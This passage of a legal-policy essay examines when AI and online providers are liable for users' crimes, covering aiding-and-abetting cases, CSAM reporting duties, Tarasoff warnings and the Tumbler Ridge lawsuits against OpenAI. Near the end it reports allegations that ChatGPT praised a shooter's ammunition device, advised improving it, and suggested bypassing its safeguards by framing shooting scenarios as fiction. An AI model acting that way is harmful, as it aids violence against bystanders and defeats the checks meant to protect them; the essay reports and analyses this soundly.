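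The companies gave ISIS the same service as everyone else and were largely indifferent to it. The complaint was mostly that they had failed to remove ISIS, and the law seldom treats inaction as help unless the defendant had a duty to act. Thomas added that the family's theory would make the companies liable for every ISIS attack worldwide, and would make any communications company liable for customers' crimes if it knew the wrongdoers were using its service and failed to stop them.

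The lack of screening worked in the companies' favor. Thomas saw no reason to think they had carefully screened what users uploaded, and noted that they seemed to transmit most of it "without inspecting it", which supported his description of them as passive. It would have been harder to call a company passive if it had inspected each video and still published ISIS propaganda.

One claim did involve inspection. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had reviewed and approved some ISIS videos before sharing advertising revenue with the people who posted them. This claim failed too, but only because the plaintiffs did not specify how much Google had paid, how many accounts it had approved or what the videos contained. On the facts alleged, Google could have approved just one video and paid only $50. Whether a better-documented approval would have been culpable remains open. However, the companies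 had removed some ISIS accounts after people reported them, and Thomas did not hold that against them.

A Lawfare commentary argues that the Court effectively rewrote the statute to give *Halberstam* a smaller role than Congress intended. Justice Thomas did treat *Halberstam*'s requirements as guidance, and put more weight on whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack. But the *Halberstam* court had invited later courts to adapt its test, and its case, which concerned a burglar's bookkeeper, is a poor guide for judging a website with a billion users.

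### How much knowledge for how much help?

Thomas explained that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together. If the help was slight or remote from the wrong, the plaintiff needs stronger evidence of a guilty state of mind. A court can more easily infer that the defendant meant to take part when the help was direct and extraordinary. Someone who shouts "Kill him!" during an assault may have given substantial help, while someone who hears the attacker threaten the victim and then silently watches probably has not.

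The Court left several situations undecided:

- A company might provide a routine service in an unusual way, or sell something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group is enough. Thomas cited a drug distributor that had mailed an illicit operation far more morphine than normal.
- A platform might deliberately select one group's content and promote it.
- A company might have an independent duty to remove wrongdoers. Thomas thought this could strengthen a claim, though it would not have turned the platforms' distant inaction into knowing help with the Reina attack.

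A duty could matter more under section 876(c) of the Restatement, which covers someone who substantially assists a wrong and whose own conduct, considered separately, breaches a duty to the victim. The text of that section does not mention knowledge. If a chatbot provider owed strangers a duty to look for fraud, it might be liable under that section for fraudulent letters it never read.

Justice Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was narrow. The Court had only the complaints and no factual record, and she warned that the opinion's general principles would not necessarily apply in other contexts. State courts can also define aiding and abetting differently under state law, which will often govern an ordinary fraud case.

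### Gun makers and the certainty of some crime

The Court applied *Taamneh* to physical products two years later. Mexico had sued American gun manufacturers for aiding and abetting dealers who sold guns unlawfully to traffickers. A federal law shields the gun industry from many lawsuits. The justices unanimously held that it barred this one because Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

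Justice Kagan had "little doubt" that some unlawful sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, as Sotomayor recounted in her *Cox* opinion. But Mexico did not point to any particular sale. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew, or could find out, which dealers supplied the cartels. Jackson also objected that Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law, according to Howe's *Justices reject Mexico's suit*.

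The words "could even find out" may help plaintiffs against AI companies, because a provider with logs usually can find out which accounts are committing fraud. But the Court did not hold that the ability to find out would have been enough for liability.

Sotomayor's example of a man who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, rests on a rule in the Restatement. Under that rule, a person who acts while substantially certain that a result will follow counts as intending it, even if he would have preferred that nobody got hurt.

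Sotomayor's example depends on knowledge about one recipient. Suppose a gun shop has so many customers that its owner is virtually certain one of them will eventually shoot someone. The owner is as sure of a shooting as the man in her example, but isn't sure that any particular customer will commit one. Sotomayor cited *Smith & Wesson* to show that the knowledge must be sufficiently specific, so the owner would not be liable on this basis. The seven-justice majority decided *Cox* on copyright precedents and did not say whether near-certain knowledge can amount to intent in other aiding-and-abetting cases.

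### Banks, drug companies and Binance

Appeals courts have since considered defendants who received more direct warnings than Twitter did. In July 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal of *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank*, a suit by victims of terrorist attacks in Afghanistan against international banks. One bank served two Pakistani fertilizer companies whose product ended up in bombs. It kept serving them after US military officials explicitly warned that those bombs were killing Americans, according to *Major court victory for international banks*, a note by the law firm Freshfields.

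*Ashley* is a serious obstacle to the idea that a specific warning makes continued service culpable. But the bank's link to the bombs was indirect, because its customers made fertilizer that other people smuggled into Afghanistan and used to build them.

Six months later the U.S. Court of Appeals (2026) in Washington let a claim proceed in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca*. The plaintiffs accused drug and medical-equipment companies of making payments to Jaysh al-Mahdi, an Iraqi militia. The appeals court had ruled for the plaintiffs once before, and it reached the same result after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Taamneh*. Skadden's *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026), another law firm's review, quotes the court's version of the sliding scale, under which the connection between the help and the wrong "sets the bar for how strong the indicia of culpability need be".

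Even *Atchley* holds that knowing generally that help is going to a terrorist organization is not enough for liability under this statute, and weak controls alone have not been enough either. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on *Atchley*'s holding on general knowledge when it ruled for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in a suit by victims of Hamas's October 7 attacks. The judge thought the complaint raised serious concerns about how terrorists might exploit the lack of controls on Binance's platforms, but found the alleged help neither substantial enough nor closely enough connected to the attacks. A New York judge also rejected aiding-and-abetting claims against Binance on March 6, 2026, according to Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit's Decision in Ashley*.

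### Three AI providers

Suppose three chatbot providers each have a customer who is writing letters to defraud pensioners. The first provider never reviews conversations. The second knows from software estimates that about one account in 2,000 is involved in fraud, but not which ones. At the third, a reviewer has read a conversation in which a named user explains the scheme and lists the pensioners he plans to write to, and the company keeps serving him.

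| Provider | What it knows | Closest comparison | Exposure to an aiding-and-abetting claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | Some users probably commit fraud | The platforms in *Taamneh* | Very low |
| Measures fraud in aggregate | Roughly how many accounts commit fraud | The manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson* | Low |
| Has read the plan and keeps serving the user | Who is committing which fraud, and against whom | The man who hands over the gun | Substantial, though not certain |

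Only the provider that has read the plan faces a serious risk of liability. It knows who the swindler is and what the fraud is, and its chatbot is still writing the letters. It could cite *Ashley* and argue that it treated the swindler like any other customer. That argument is weaker than it was for the bank, because the swindler is the provider's own customer and uses the letters to commit the fraud. Under *Halberstam*, the provider might also be liable for other foreseeable wrongs, such as thefts using bank details that the pensioners sent in reply.

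Timing limits this exposure because the defendant must be aware of its role when it gives the help. Letters the chatbot wrote before the review should therefore not count, and the provider can prevent further liability by closing the account. The claim would also be much weaker if the user had described his plan but the chatbot had not helped him with it. The provider would then resemble a bystander who hears a threat and does nothing, unless some other law required it to act. The difference between hearing about a plan and helping with it is relevant to the lawsuits over what OpenAI knew before two shootings.

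Knowledge-based liability therefore discourages monitoring mainly when a provider reviews individual accounts. A provider can study misuse statistically at little legal risk, but it takes on risk when it connects a statistic to a particular account. Stopping just short of that connection is not always safe either. If the provider's software marked one account as almost certainly fraudulent and company policy forbade staff to open it, a court might well find willful blindness under *Global-Tech*.

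This standard resembles the earlier worked example's knowledge rule with an excuse for reasonable steps. It gives a provider a strong reason to act on what its reviewers read, but no reason to have reviewers in the first place.

A careful provider still faces some risk because reviewers make mistakes. A reviewer might mistake the swindler's plan for the plot of a novel and leave the account open. The company should win a lawsuit over this because it was not nearly certain of a fraud, but the pensioners' lawyers would have a record showing that an employee had read the plan. In the worked example, monitoring detected cases with $3 million of expected harm. If reviewers wrongly cleared a tenth of them and courts held the provider liable each time, its expected cost would rise by $0.3 million. The true increase is probably lower, though the provider would also have to pay to defend the suits.

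Prosecutors would have a harder case against all three companies because they would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the provider acted with the purpose of helping the fraud succeed. Thomas described the civil and criminal rules as roughly similar and did not settle how they differ. Sotomayor's argument from near-certain knowledge relies on tort law, while Just Security concludes that knowing assistance is generally not enough for a conviction. A provider that kept serving the swindler might therefore owe his victims money without having committed a crime.

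### When the model writes the letter

One objection to this comparison is that a chatbot does much more than a social media platform. Thomas called the recommendation algorithms "agnostic" about content because they matched any video with the people likely to watch it. Once the algorithms were running, he said, the companies at most stood back and watched. A chatbot composes the fraudulent letter, and may adapt it to a particular pensioner's worries or suggest what to say if her daughter becomes suspicious.

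The objection is right about the assistance, because a chatbot that rewords a letter to get it past a bank's fraud checks is doing work much like that of Backpage's staff, who rewrote illegal ads. Just Security suggests that such detailed, targeted help is one of the main differences between Backpage and FedEx, which only delivered packages. But two other differences favor the provider. Backpage gave special help to people engaged in crime and shaped its business around them, whereas a general-purpose chatbot offers the same service to everyone, and most of its users are honest.

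The objection is weaker on knowledge, because Backpage's employees knew what they were editing. A criminal case in England shows how a chatbot can encourage a crime without any person knowing about it. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to assassinate the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him with a crossbow on the grounds of a royal residence. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since even slight encouragement can be enough in English law. But an accessory must also intend to assist or encourage the crime, and software has no guilty mind. The judge did not focus on the liability of Replika's maker.

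On the sliding scale, tailored help reduces how much knowledge a plaintiff has to prove, but the plaintiff must still prove some. A provider that never looked knows nothing about the particular swindler, so it may remain fairly safe even though its chatbot wrote every word. A provider whose reviewer has skimmed an alert and begun to suspect fraud is in more danger, because that suspicion might now meet the lower knowledge requirement. If courts accepted the objection in this form, individual review would be riskier than it is under *Taamneh*.

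They could avoid this if a court accepted general knowledge of fraud as sufficient when the help was direct enough. All three providers would then be exposed, and monitoring would add little to their liability. Thomas gave this some support when he said that a weaker showing of knowledge or intent might be enough in cases involving dangerous wares. His remark seems to fit a model sold mainly for writing scams better than a general-purpose chatbot.

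A court could also treat a provider as knowing whatever its model processes, including a fraud as soon as a user typed it in. Not reading the logs would then offer no protection. But this rule would treat the provider as knowing the contents of every conversation, including millions that no employee could read, which is close to strict liability for whatever the model helps people do. *Taamneh* gives courts little reason to go that far, since Thomas was unwilling to hold companies liable even for failing to stop customers they actually knew about.

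## Duties to report what one finds: child abuse images and therapists' warnings

Some laws require people who learn of a danger to act on it, even if they did nothing to cause it. A company that learns of a crime is mostly safe from liability under *Taamneh* if it gave the criminal no real help, but if it has a duty to report the crime, it breaks the law by staying silent. That gives it another reason not to monitor its users. Two such duties have existed long enough to produce data. Online services in the United States must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they know about, and therapists in many states must protect people whom their patients threaten.

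### A duty to report but not to search

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of the facts. Reports go to the CyberTipline, a clearinghouse run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. The law treats each report as a request to preserve the material for a year.

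A provider faces a fine only if it knowingly and willfully fails to report. In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which raised the maximum fines and extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*.

A provider that never looks for child abuse images has none to report unless somebody complains. Souras, testifying to Congress for NCMEC, said that the statute does not require companies to adopt detection technology. In terms of the earlier worked example, the statute is a knowledge rule with an excuse for reasonable steps, because a provider satisfies its duty by filing a report.

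The REPORT Act offers a rough test of whether reporting duties discourage monitoring, because it required companies that learn of trafficking or enticement to report it. Reports then increased, which suggests that companies did not respond mainly by monitoring less. NCMEC received 62,891 trafficking reports in the first half of 2025, up from 5,976 a year earlier. Enticement reports rose 158% over the full year to 1.4 million, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

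Companies had probably been finding much of this material already and now had to report it. The increase is good evidence that a reporting duty gets companies to report what they know. It is weaker evidence about how hard they look, because these totals would not show whether a company had quietly stopped searching for trafficking.

### If the government ordered the search

Congress could require providers to search for child abuse images, but the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, makes this risky. Police generally need a warrant to read someone's private files, while a company can search its own servers without one. If a statute compelled the search, a defendant could argue that the company had acted as an agent of the state and therefore needed a warrant. A judge who agreed could exclude the images from the trial.

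Defendants have made this argument under the existing statute and lost. Courts have replied that Section 2258A expressly disclaims any duty to search, and that companies scan mainly for business reasons, because they don't want such material on their services. A Techdirt commentary concludes that a duty to search would be unconstitutional and self-defeating.

A law requiring providers to scan for child abuse images might survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. In a 1989 case about drug tests for railway workers, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to tests that federal rules permitted but did not require, because the government had encouraged them. It then upheld the tests as reasonable without a warrant. But the railway tests were meant to prevent accidents, whereas CyberTipline reports are meant to help catch criminals, so the same reasoning might not apply. By requiring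 scans, Congress would therefore risk losing the evidence that providers' voluntary searches now produce.

A law that ordered AI providers to search conversations for crimes and send the results to the police would face the same objection. The objection applies less strongly to a victim's negligence suit, because no official tells the provider what to look for or collects what it finds.

### Who reports, and how much

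NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and companies submitted all but about 170,000 of them. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 submitted any that year, and five of them submitted over three-quarters of the reports.

Most large reporters rely on hash matching. A hash is a short code that software computes from an image. NCMEC's staff check an abuse image at least three times and then add its hash to a shared list, so a company can recognize a copy without anyone viewing it again. By the end of 2025, the list had 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

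The 2025 figures in the table come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), which summarizes NCMEC data. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and from Anthropic.

| Company | Period | Reports | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2025 | Nearly 11 million | Nearly 1.2 million enticement and trafficking reports had problems of quality or consistency |
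| TikTok | 2025 | Over 3.6 million | Many concerned content unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | 2025 | About 1.1 million | Came from scanning training data, and nearly all were false alarms |
| Snapchat | 2025 | Over 752,000 | Police who gave feedback found over 80% unusable |
| Discord | 2025 | Nearly 490,000 | Reports about chats lacked location or account information |
| X.AI, developer of Grok | 2025 | Over 135,000 | More than 90% at first had too little user information to act on |
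| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | May include several reports about one user or image |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 | 84% were hash matches |

AI developers' reports have grown quickly. OpenAI filed about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, roughly 80 times as many as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). The company attributed the rise to greater capacity to review content and to new features that let users upload images. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) lists one report from Anthropic for 2023. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, before the 15,079 reports shown above.

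Both companies gained users over this period, so the figures overstate how much they increased their monitoring. Still, they built or expanded detection systems while Congress was raising the fines for failing to report, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the worry that reporting duties discourage monitoring.

Providers mostly found the kind of material that is easiest to find. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child, which a provider has to recognize largely from the text of a conversation. NCMEC's totals for generative AI follow the same pattern. More than 175,000 reports involved users who uploaded or altered an abusive file, while about 3,000 involved other uses, including exploitation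 through chat.

Large report counts can also be nearly worthless. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had scanned public web data before training AI models on it and had reported 1,098,047 possible matches. Its staff reviewed them and found that 99.6% were false alarms and 4,376 were real. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon had intentionally set its software to flag too much to avoid missing anything. News reports had presented the numbers as a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

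None of Amazon's reports gave the police enough to act on. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. Text and images copied from the public web often have no identifiable user, so failing to collect this information was less suspicious than it would be in a chatbot. But Amazon later supplied web addresses for some of the confirmed images, which suggests it could have collected more from the start.

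A duty that penalizes only failures to report encourages this kind of reporting, because a provider risks a fine for failing to report a real abuse image and very little for reporting an innocent one. Wilkinson feared a similar effect from a notice rule, that services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

In April 2026 Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies: the first six in the table, the dating app Grindr and the gaming platform Roblox. Amazon retracted its false alarms and began having people check matches before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). By August NCMEC said that all eight had significantly improved their reporting. Together they had filed 81% of the reports in 2025. Apple, which reports very little, was not among the eight. A company may face more trouble from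 Congress for filing poor reports than for filing hardly any.

NCMEC cautions in *Data Insights* that its figures measure reporting, not how common the crimes are. The number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, after Meta began bundling related reports. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* also cites Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading the messages it carries.

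### Apple's abandoned plan to scan

In 2021 Apple announced that it would check for known child abuse images among the photos users stored in iCloud, its online storage service. The user's device would compare each photo with a list of hashes during the upload. Apple would learn nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches, and employees would then check the images before reporting the user. Apple deliberately chose to remain ignorant of accounts with fewer matches to protect innocent people from false alarms.

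Privacy advocates and security researchers objected strongly, partly because they feared that governments would make Apple search for other kinds of content. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 and began offering optional end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data.

Two years later, victims of child abuse sued Apple for abandoning the plan. They sought $1.2 billion for a potential group of 2,680 people, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hit With $1.2B Lawsuit Over Abandoned CSAM Detection System* (2024). They argued that a storage service that did not check for known abuse images was a defective product. A federal court rejected a class action of this kind in October 2025, having already dismissed a similar suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Sheds Suit Over Child Sex Abuse Material on iCloud System* (2025).

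In July 2026 Judge Wise dismissed the victims' third amended complaint under Section 230. She reasoned that Apple could not detect abuse images without reviewing what users had stored, and that deciding whether to review it is part of a publisher's role. The victims had alleged that Apple knew in general that people used iCloud for abuse images, but Section 230 protected it regardless. Section 2258A did not help them either, because Apple had no duty to report images it had never identified (Goldman 2026, *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*).

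Wise was plainly unhappy with this result. She wrote that if lawmakers wanted companies to look for the material, they would have to require it. Her advice does not address the risk that a compulsory search would undermine prosecutions. Goldman criticizes her for saying little about encryption and argues that scanning private files would create a dangerous tool for governments that want to control their citizens. He expects the case to go to the Ninth Circuit.

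In another case, the West Virginia Attorney General (2026) sued Apple in February 2026. According to the complaint, Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, while Google made more than 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million. The complaint also quotes messages from Eric Friedman, Apple's former anti-fraud chief, who called iCloud "the greatest platform for distributing child porn." When a colleague asked whether Apple's ecosystem contained a lot of this material, Friedman said yes, according to Fox News' *West Virginia sues Apple, accuses tech giant of letting iCloud become hub*.

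Apple therefore seems to have known about the problem in general without looking for specific images. The knowledge-based reporting duty made that lawful, but it alone cannot explain why Apple reported so much less than Google, which had the same duty.

Differences between Meta's and Apple's products explain some of the gap. People use Meta's social networks to share pictures widely, whereas iCloud is mainly private storage. Amazon Photos, a closer comparison to iCloud, made 25,497 reports in 2023, about 95 times as many as all of Apple.

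Encryption also explains some of it, but probably not most. Apple has made end-to-end encryption optional for iCloud photos, so it could have scanned the photos of users who hadn't turned encryption on. WhatsApp encrypts all private messages and still made nearly 1.4 million reports in 2023, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple accused of vastly undercounting child sex abuse images*. It can examine profile pictures and messages that users report. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), found that Microsoft did not use tools to look for new abuse images on OneDrive, its storage service, which is not end-to-end encrypted by default.

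Concern about privacy is the most likely main reason for Apple's choice. In 2021 Apple was prepared to find the images and take on the duty to report them, but it changed its mind after a public fight about privacy, with no comparable change in its liability. Apple also sells its products on their privacy, so in Hamdani's terms ignorance may have lost it few customers and even attracted some. The law contributed by letting Apple make that choice without paying for the harm.

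The lawsuits do suggest another way liability might discourage monitoring. Goldman notes that Apple's plan showed it was willing to scan, which invited pressure from governments and victims when it dropped the plan. They would have had less basis for pressuring a company that had never developed a detector. Apple has so far defeated the victims' claims with Section 230, but an AI provider sued over text its model wrote could not count on the same defense.

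### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. According to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five*, the clinicians tried to keep Poddar in therapy, notified the police and tried to have him committed to a hospital, but they did not warn Tarasoff. The police questioned Poddar and released him, and he killed her about two months later.

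Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists can owe a duty to people who are not their patients. A therapist who concluded that a patient posed a serious danger to someone had to take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty also applied if the therapist should have reached that conclusion under the standards of the profession, so the original rule was closer to a negligence standard than to one requiring actual knowledge.

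Legislatures then rewrote the duty in many states. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counts 37 states with statutes, some requiring a warning and others only permitting one. California limited liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim. *No duty to warn in California* points out that the duty there is now to protect the victim, so a therapist may choose a reasonable alternative to a warning.

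A duty to warn that begins when a patient voices a threat gives therapists some reason not to ask about violence. Therapists who never hear a threat avoid the risk of liability for failing to warn. They also avoid the legal risk of giving a warning, since one court held a psychiatrist liable for breaching a patient's confidentiality by doing so.

### Did the duty increase homicides?

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, asked whether these laws had made people safer. States adopted them in different years and in different forms, which allowed him to compare changes in homicide between states. He used a fixed-effects model, which in its usual form is

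H(s, t) = a(s) + b(t) + β·M(s, t) + other factors.

Here *H* is the homicide rate in state *s* and year *t*, and *M* is 1 if the state has a mandatory duty that year and 0 otherwise. The term *a(s)* captures lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana being more violent than Vermont, and *b(t)* captures changes that affect the whole country in a given year. The coefficient *β* is the estimated effect of the law after accounting for both.

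Edwards estimated that mandatory duties increased the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. Since homicide rates are normally given per 100,000 people, this would mean about 40 extra deaths a year in a state of 10 million. He reports that the result held in other versions of the model and in falsification tests, which check whether a method finds effects where there should be none.

His explanation is that patients who fear a report may forgo treatment that would have prevented violence. Those who stay in therapy might also say less, or therapists might ask fewer questions or turn away dangerous patients. Only the therapists' behavior would resemble that of a company that avoids learning about its users. Homicide totals cannot show which of these happened, so even if Edwards is right about the 5%, his study is not direct evidence that people with a duty to act choose to know less.

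The estimate itself is open to doubt because reviews disagree about which states had a duty. Edwards classified 33 states as having a mandatory duty, 11 as having a permissive one and 6 as having neither. An earlier review by Herbert and colleagues counted 27, 9 and 13. Part of the disagreement is about states whose courts had only indicated that they would follow Tarasoff in a suitable case, and local therapists might not have known this. Random classification errors would tend to hide an effect, but errors in a few unusually violent states could create the appearance of one.

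Timing is a larger problem. Many states adopted these duties in the 1980s and 1990s, when American homicide rates rose and then fell steeply for other reasons. If the rise was sharper in states that had just adopted a mandatory duty, the model could count it as an effect of the law. Economists have also found since 2014 that models of this kind can give misleading estimates when states adopt a law at different times. The model partly compares late adopters with early ones, whose homicide rates the law may still be changing. Edwards's tests may address some of these concerns, but a reanalysis with newer methods would be more convincing.

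The effect is also surprisingly large. If it is real, about one homicide in 21 in these states would not have happened without the mandatory duty. Yet many people who kill were never likely to see a therapist, and many patients have probably never heard of the law. Edwards's result is a good reason to take the side effects of a duty to warn seriously, but the 5% figure is too uncertain to apply to anything else.

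### From therapists to chatbot providers

Plaintiffs have invoked Tarasoff against OpenAI. Chatbot users might react to a duty to warn much as therapists' patients might. Some people tell chatbots about violent thoughts, and they might stop if they expected the provider to call the police. Others could switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

Their silence could have different consequences, though. A patient who avoids therapy loses treatment that might have prevented a killing. A would-be killer who avoids a chatbot may lose a calming influence, but he also loses possible help with his plan. Fear of being reported could therefore prevent some attacks and make others more likely.

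Providers are probably more tempted than therapists to remain ignorant. A therapist has to listen to patients to treat them, but a chatbot can answer a user without any employee reading the conversation. Therapists also have professional standards for assessing danger, and a court can ask whether they followed them. If a provider's duty applied only once an employee had concluded that a user was dangerous, the provider would have an incentive not to employ anyone to make that judgment.

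Accuracy is another difference. A therapist may spend hours with one patient, while a provider has fragments of text from a vast number of people, some of whom are writing fiction. Images can be compared with known abuse images, and a person can check any match, but there is no similar list of statements that precede a murder.

Suppose 100 of a provider's 100 million users are planning an attack. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest would produce 90 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Human reviewers could dismiss many of the false alerts, but each dismissal would leave a record that the company had considered a user's threats and done nothing. If the law fined providers for failing to report but not for reporting wrongly, many would forward the doubtful cases to the police, as Amazon did with its unreviewed matches.

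## Two shootings and what OpenAI knew: Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees reviewed the account and OpenAI closed it, but nobody called the police. Eight months later she killed eight people. The gunman who attacked Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025 had also used ChatGPT, but OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned. Victims of both attacks are suing. Their cases allow a comparison between an attack by a user OpenAI had already identified as worrying and one that, by its own account, it had no way to foresee.

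### From the flag to the lawsuits

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the June review in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether Van Rootselaar had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her for a violation but did not refer her because it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral at the time.

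She also used another account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. It then shared the account with the police.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

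| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writes to the town that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police |
| April | The first victims and families sue in California |
| Early September | Thirty more plaintiffs sue |
| By September 18 | OpenAI files dozens of motions to dismiss |
| September 21 | British Columbia files its own suit in California |
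| December 3 | A federal judge orders OpenAI to release most of the chat logs |

The new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said they sued because OpenAI had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the province also sued, accusing the company of failing to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

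### What OpenAI has confirmed and what others say

| Point | Who says so |
|---|---|
| Software flagged the account in June 2025 and people reviewed it | OpenAI |
| OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police | OpenAI |
| OpenAI found her other account only after the attack | OpenAI |
| About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to call the police | *The Wall Street Journal* |
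| Leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police | British Columbia |
| ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made and advised her on improving it | The magazine *Mother Jones* |

*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm for the plaintiffs, repeats the *Journal*'s account and adds that company leaders decided against contacting the police. The province's allegation, reported in Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, is somewhat stronger. When a dozen people look at a disturbing account, some will probably want to call the police, and someone has to decide, but leaders who turned down an actual recommendation from their staff would have more to explain. O'Leary did not say who made the decision or whether anyone disagreed, so her letter is compatible with either version.

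If the allegation is true, jurors deciding what a reasonable company would have done could treat the staff's view as good evidence, and the damages could be higher. In California, a company generally owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in or approved conduct amounting to malice, oppression or fraud. An executive's decision to overrule the safety staff might meet that standard, though a junior reviewer's error rarely would.

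This could give a company an incentive to keep hard cases away from executives, or to discourage reviewers from putting recommendations in writing, even if it flags as many accounts as before. But written disagreement is useful in a safety team because it is how a doubtful case reaches someone with the authority to act.

The contents of the chats should soon be clearer. According to the Canadian Press, *Mother Jones* reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT described a 3D-printed ammunition device with the name "Jess" on it as "super cute". The magazine also reported that the chatbot had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical.

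OpenAI and Altman fought to keep the logs secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on December 3 that they had not given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and ordered the logs released on December 8. She withheld conversations about making explosives and other weapons. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content, because a central issue was how ChatGPT answered someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

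The dates of the messages will matter as much as their contents in establishing what OpenAI knew. O'Leary defended the June decision "based on what we could see at that time". If the worst exchanges took place on the account that OpenAI had not connected to Van Rootselaar, they are weak evidence about whether that decision was reasonable, though they may still reveal a lot about the chatbot.

### Which claims depend on the flag

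The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege negligence. The same facts could support other kinds of claim, and the flag matters much more to some of them than to others.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must mainly show | Importance of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in not alerting the police | OpenAI owed the victims a duty, and a reasonable provider would have made a report | Very high |
| Failure to warn about the product | OpenAI did not warn people of a danger it knew or should have known about | Moderate |
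| Defective product | The design of ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous | Low |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI knowingly and substantially helped with the attack | High, but the ban helps OpenAI |

The plaintiffs' main difficulty in the negligence claim is showing that OpenAI had a duty to protect the victims. American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. *Tarasoff* made an exception for therapists, and the plaintiffs need a court to accept a comparable one for a chatbot provider. The flag helps them because OpenAI's reviewers had considered whether this particular user was dangerous enough to report. Without it, the plaintiffs would have to argue that the company should have picked her out from hundreds of millions of users.

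A plaintiff might also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by choosing to review accounts for violence. Under section 324A of the Restatement, a person who undertakes a service that protects others can be liable for performing it carelessly. This rule could directly penalize monitoring, since a provider that never reviews accounts has not undertaken such a service, but it generally applies only if the carelessness increased the danger, someone relied on the service, or the defendant had taken over a duty that another person owed to the victim. A review that ends without a report usually leaves potential victims no worse off than if there had been no review, and probably no one in Tumbler Ridge was relying on OpenAI's reviewers. The plaintiffs could argue that the ban increased the danger by moving Van Rootselaar to an account the company had not identified, but that would be hard to prove.

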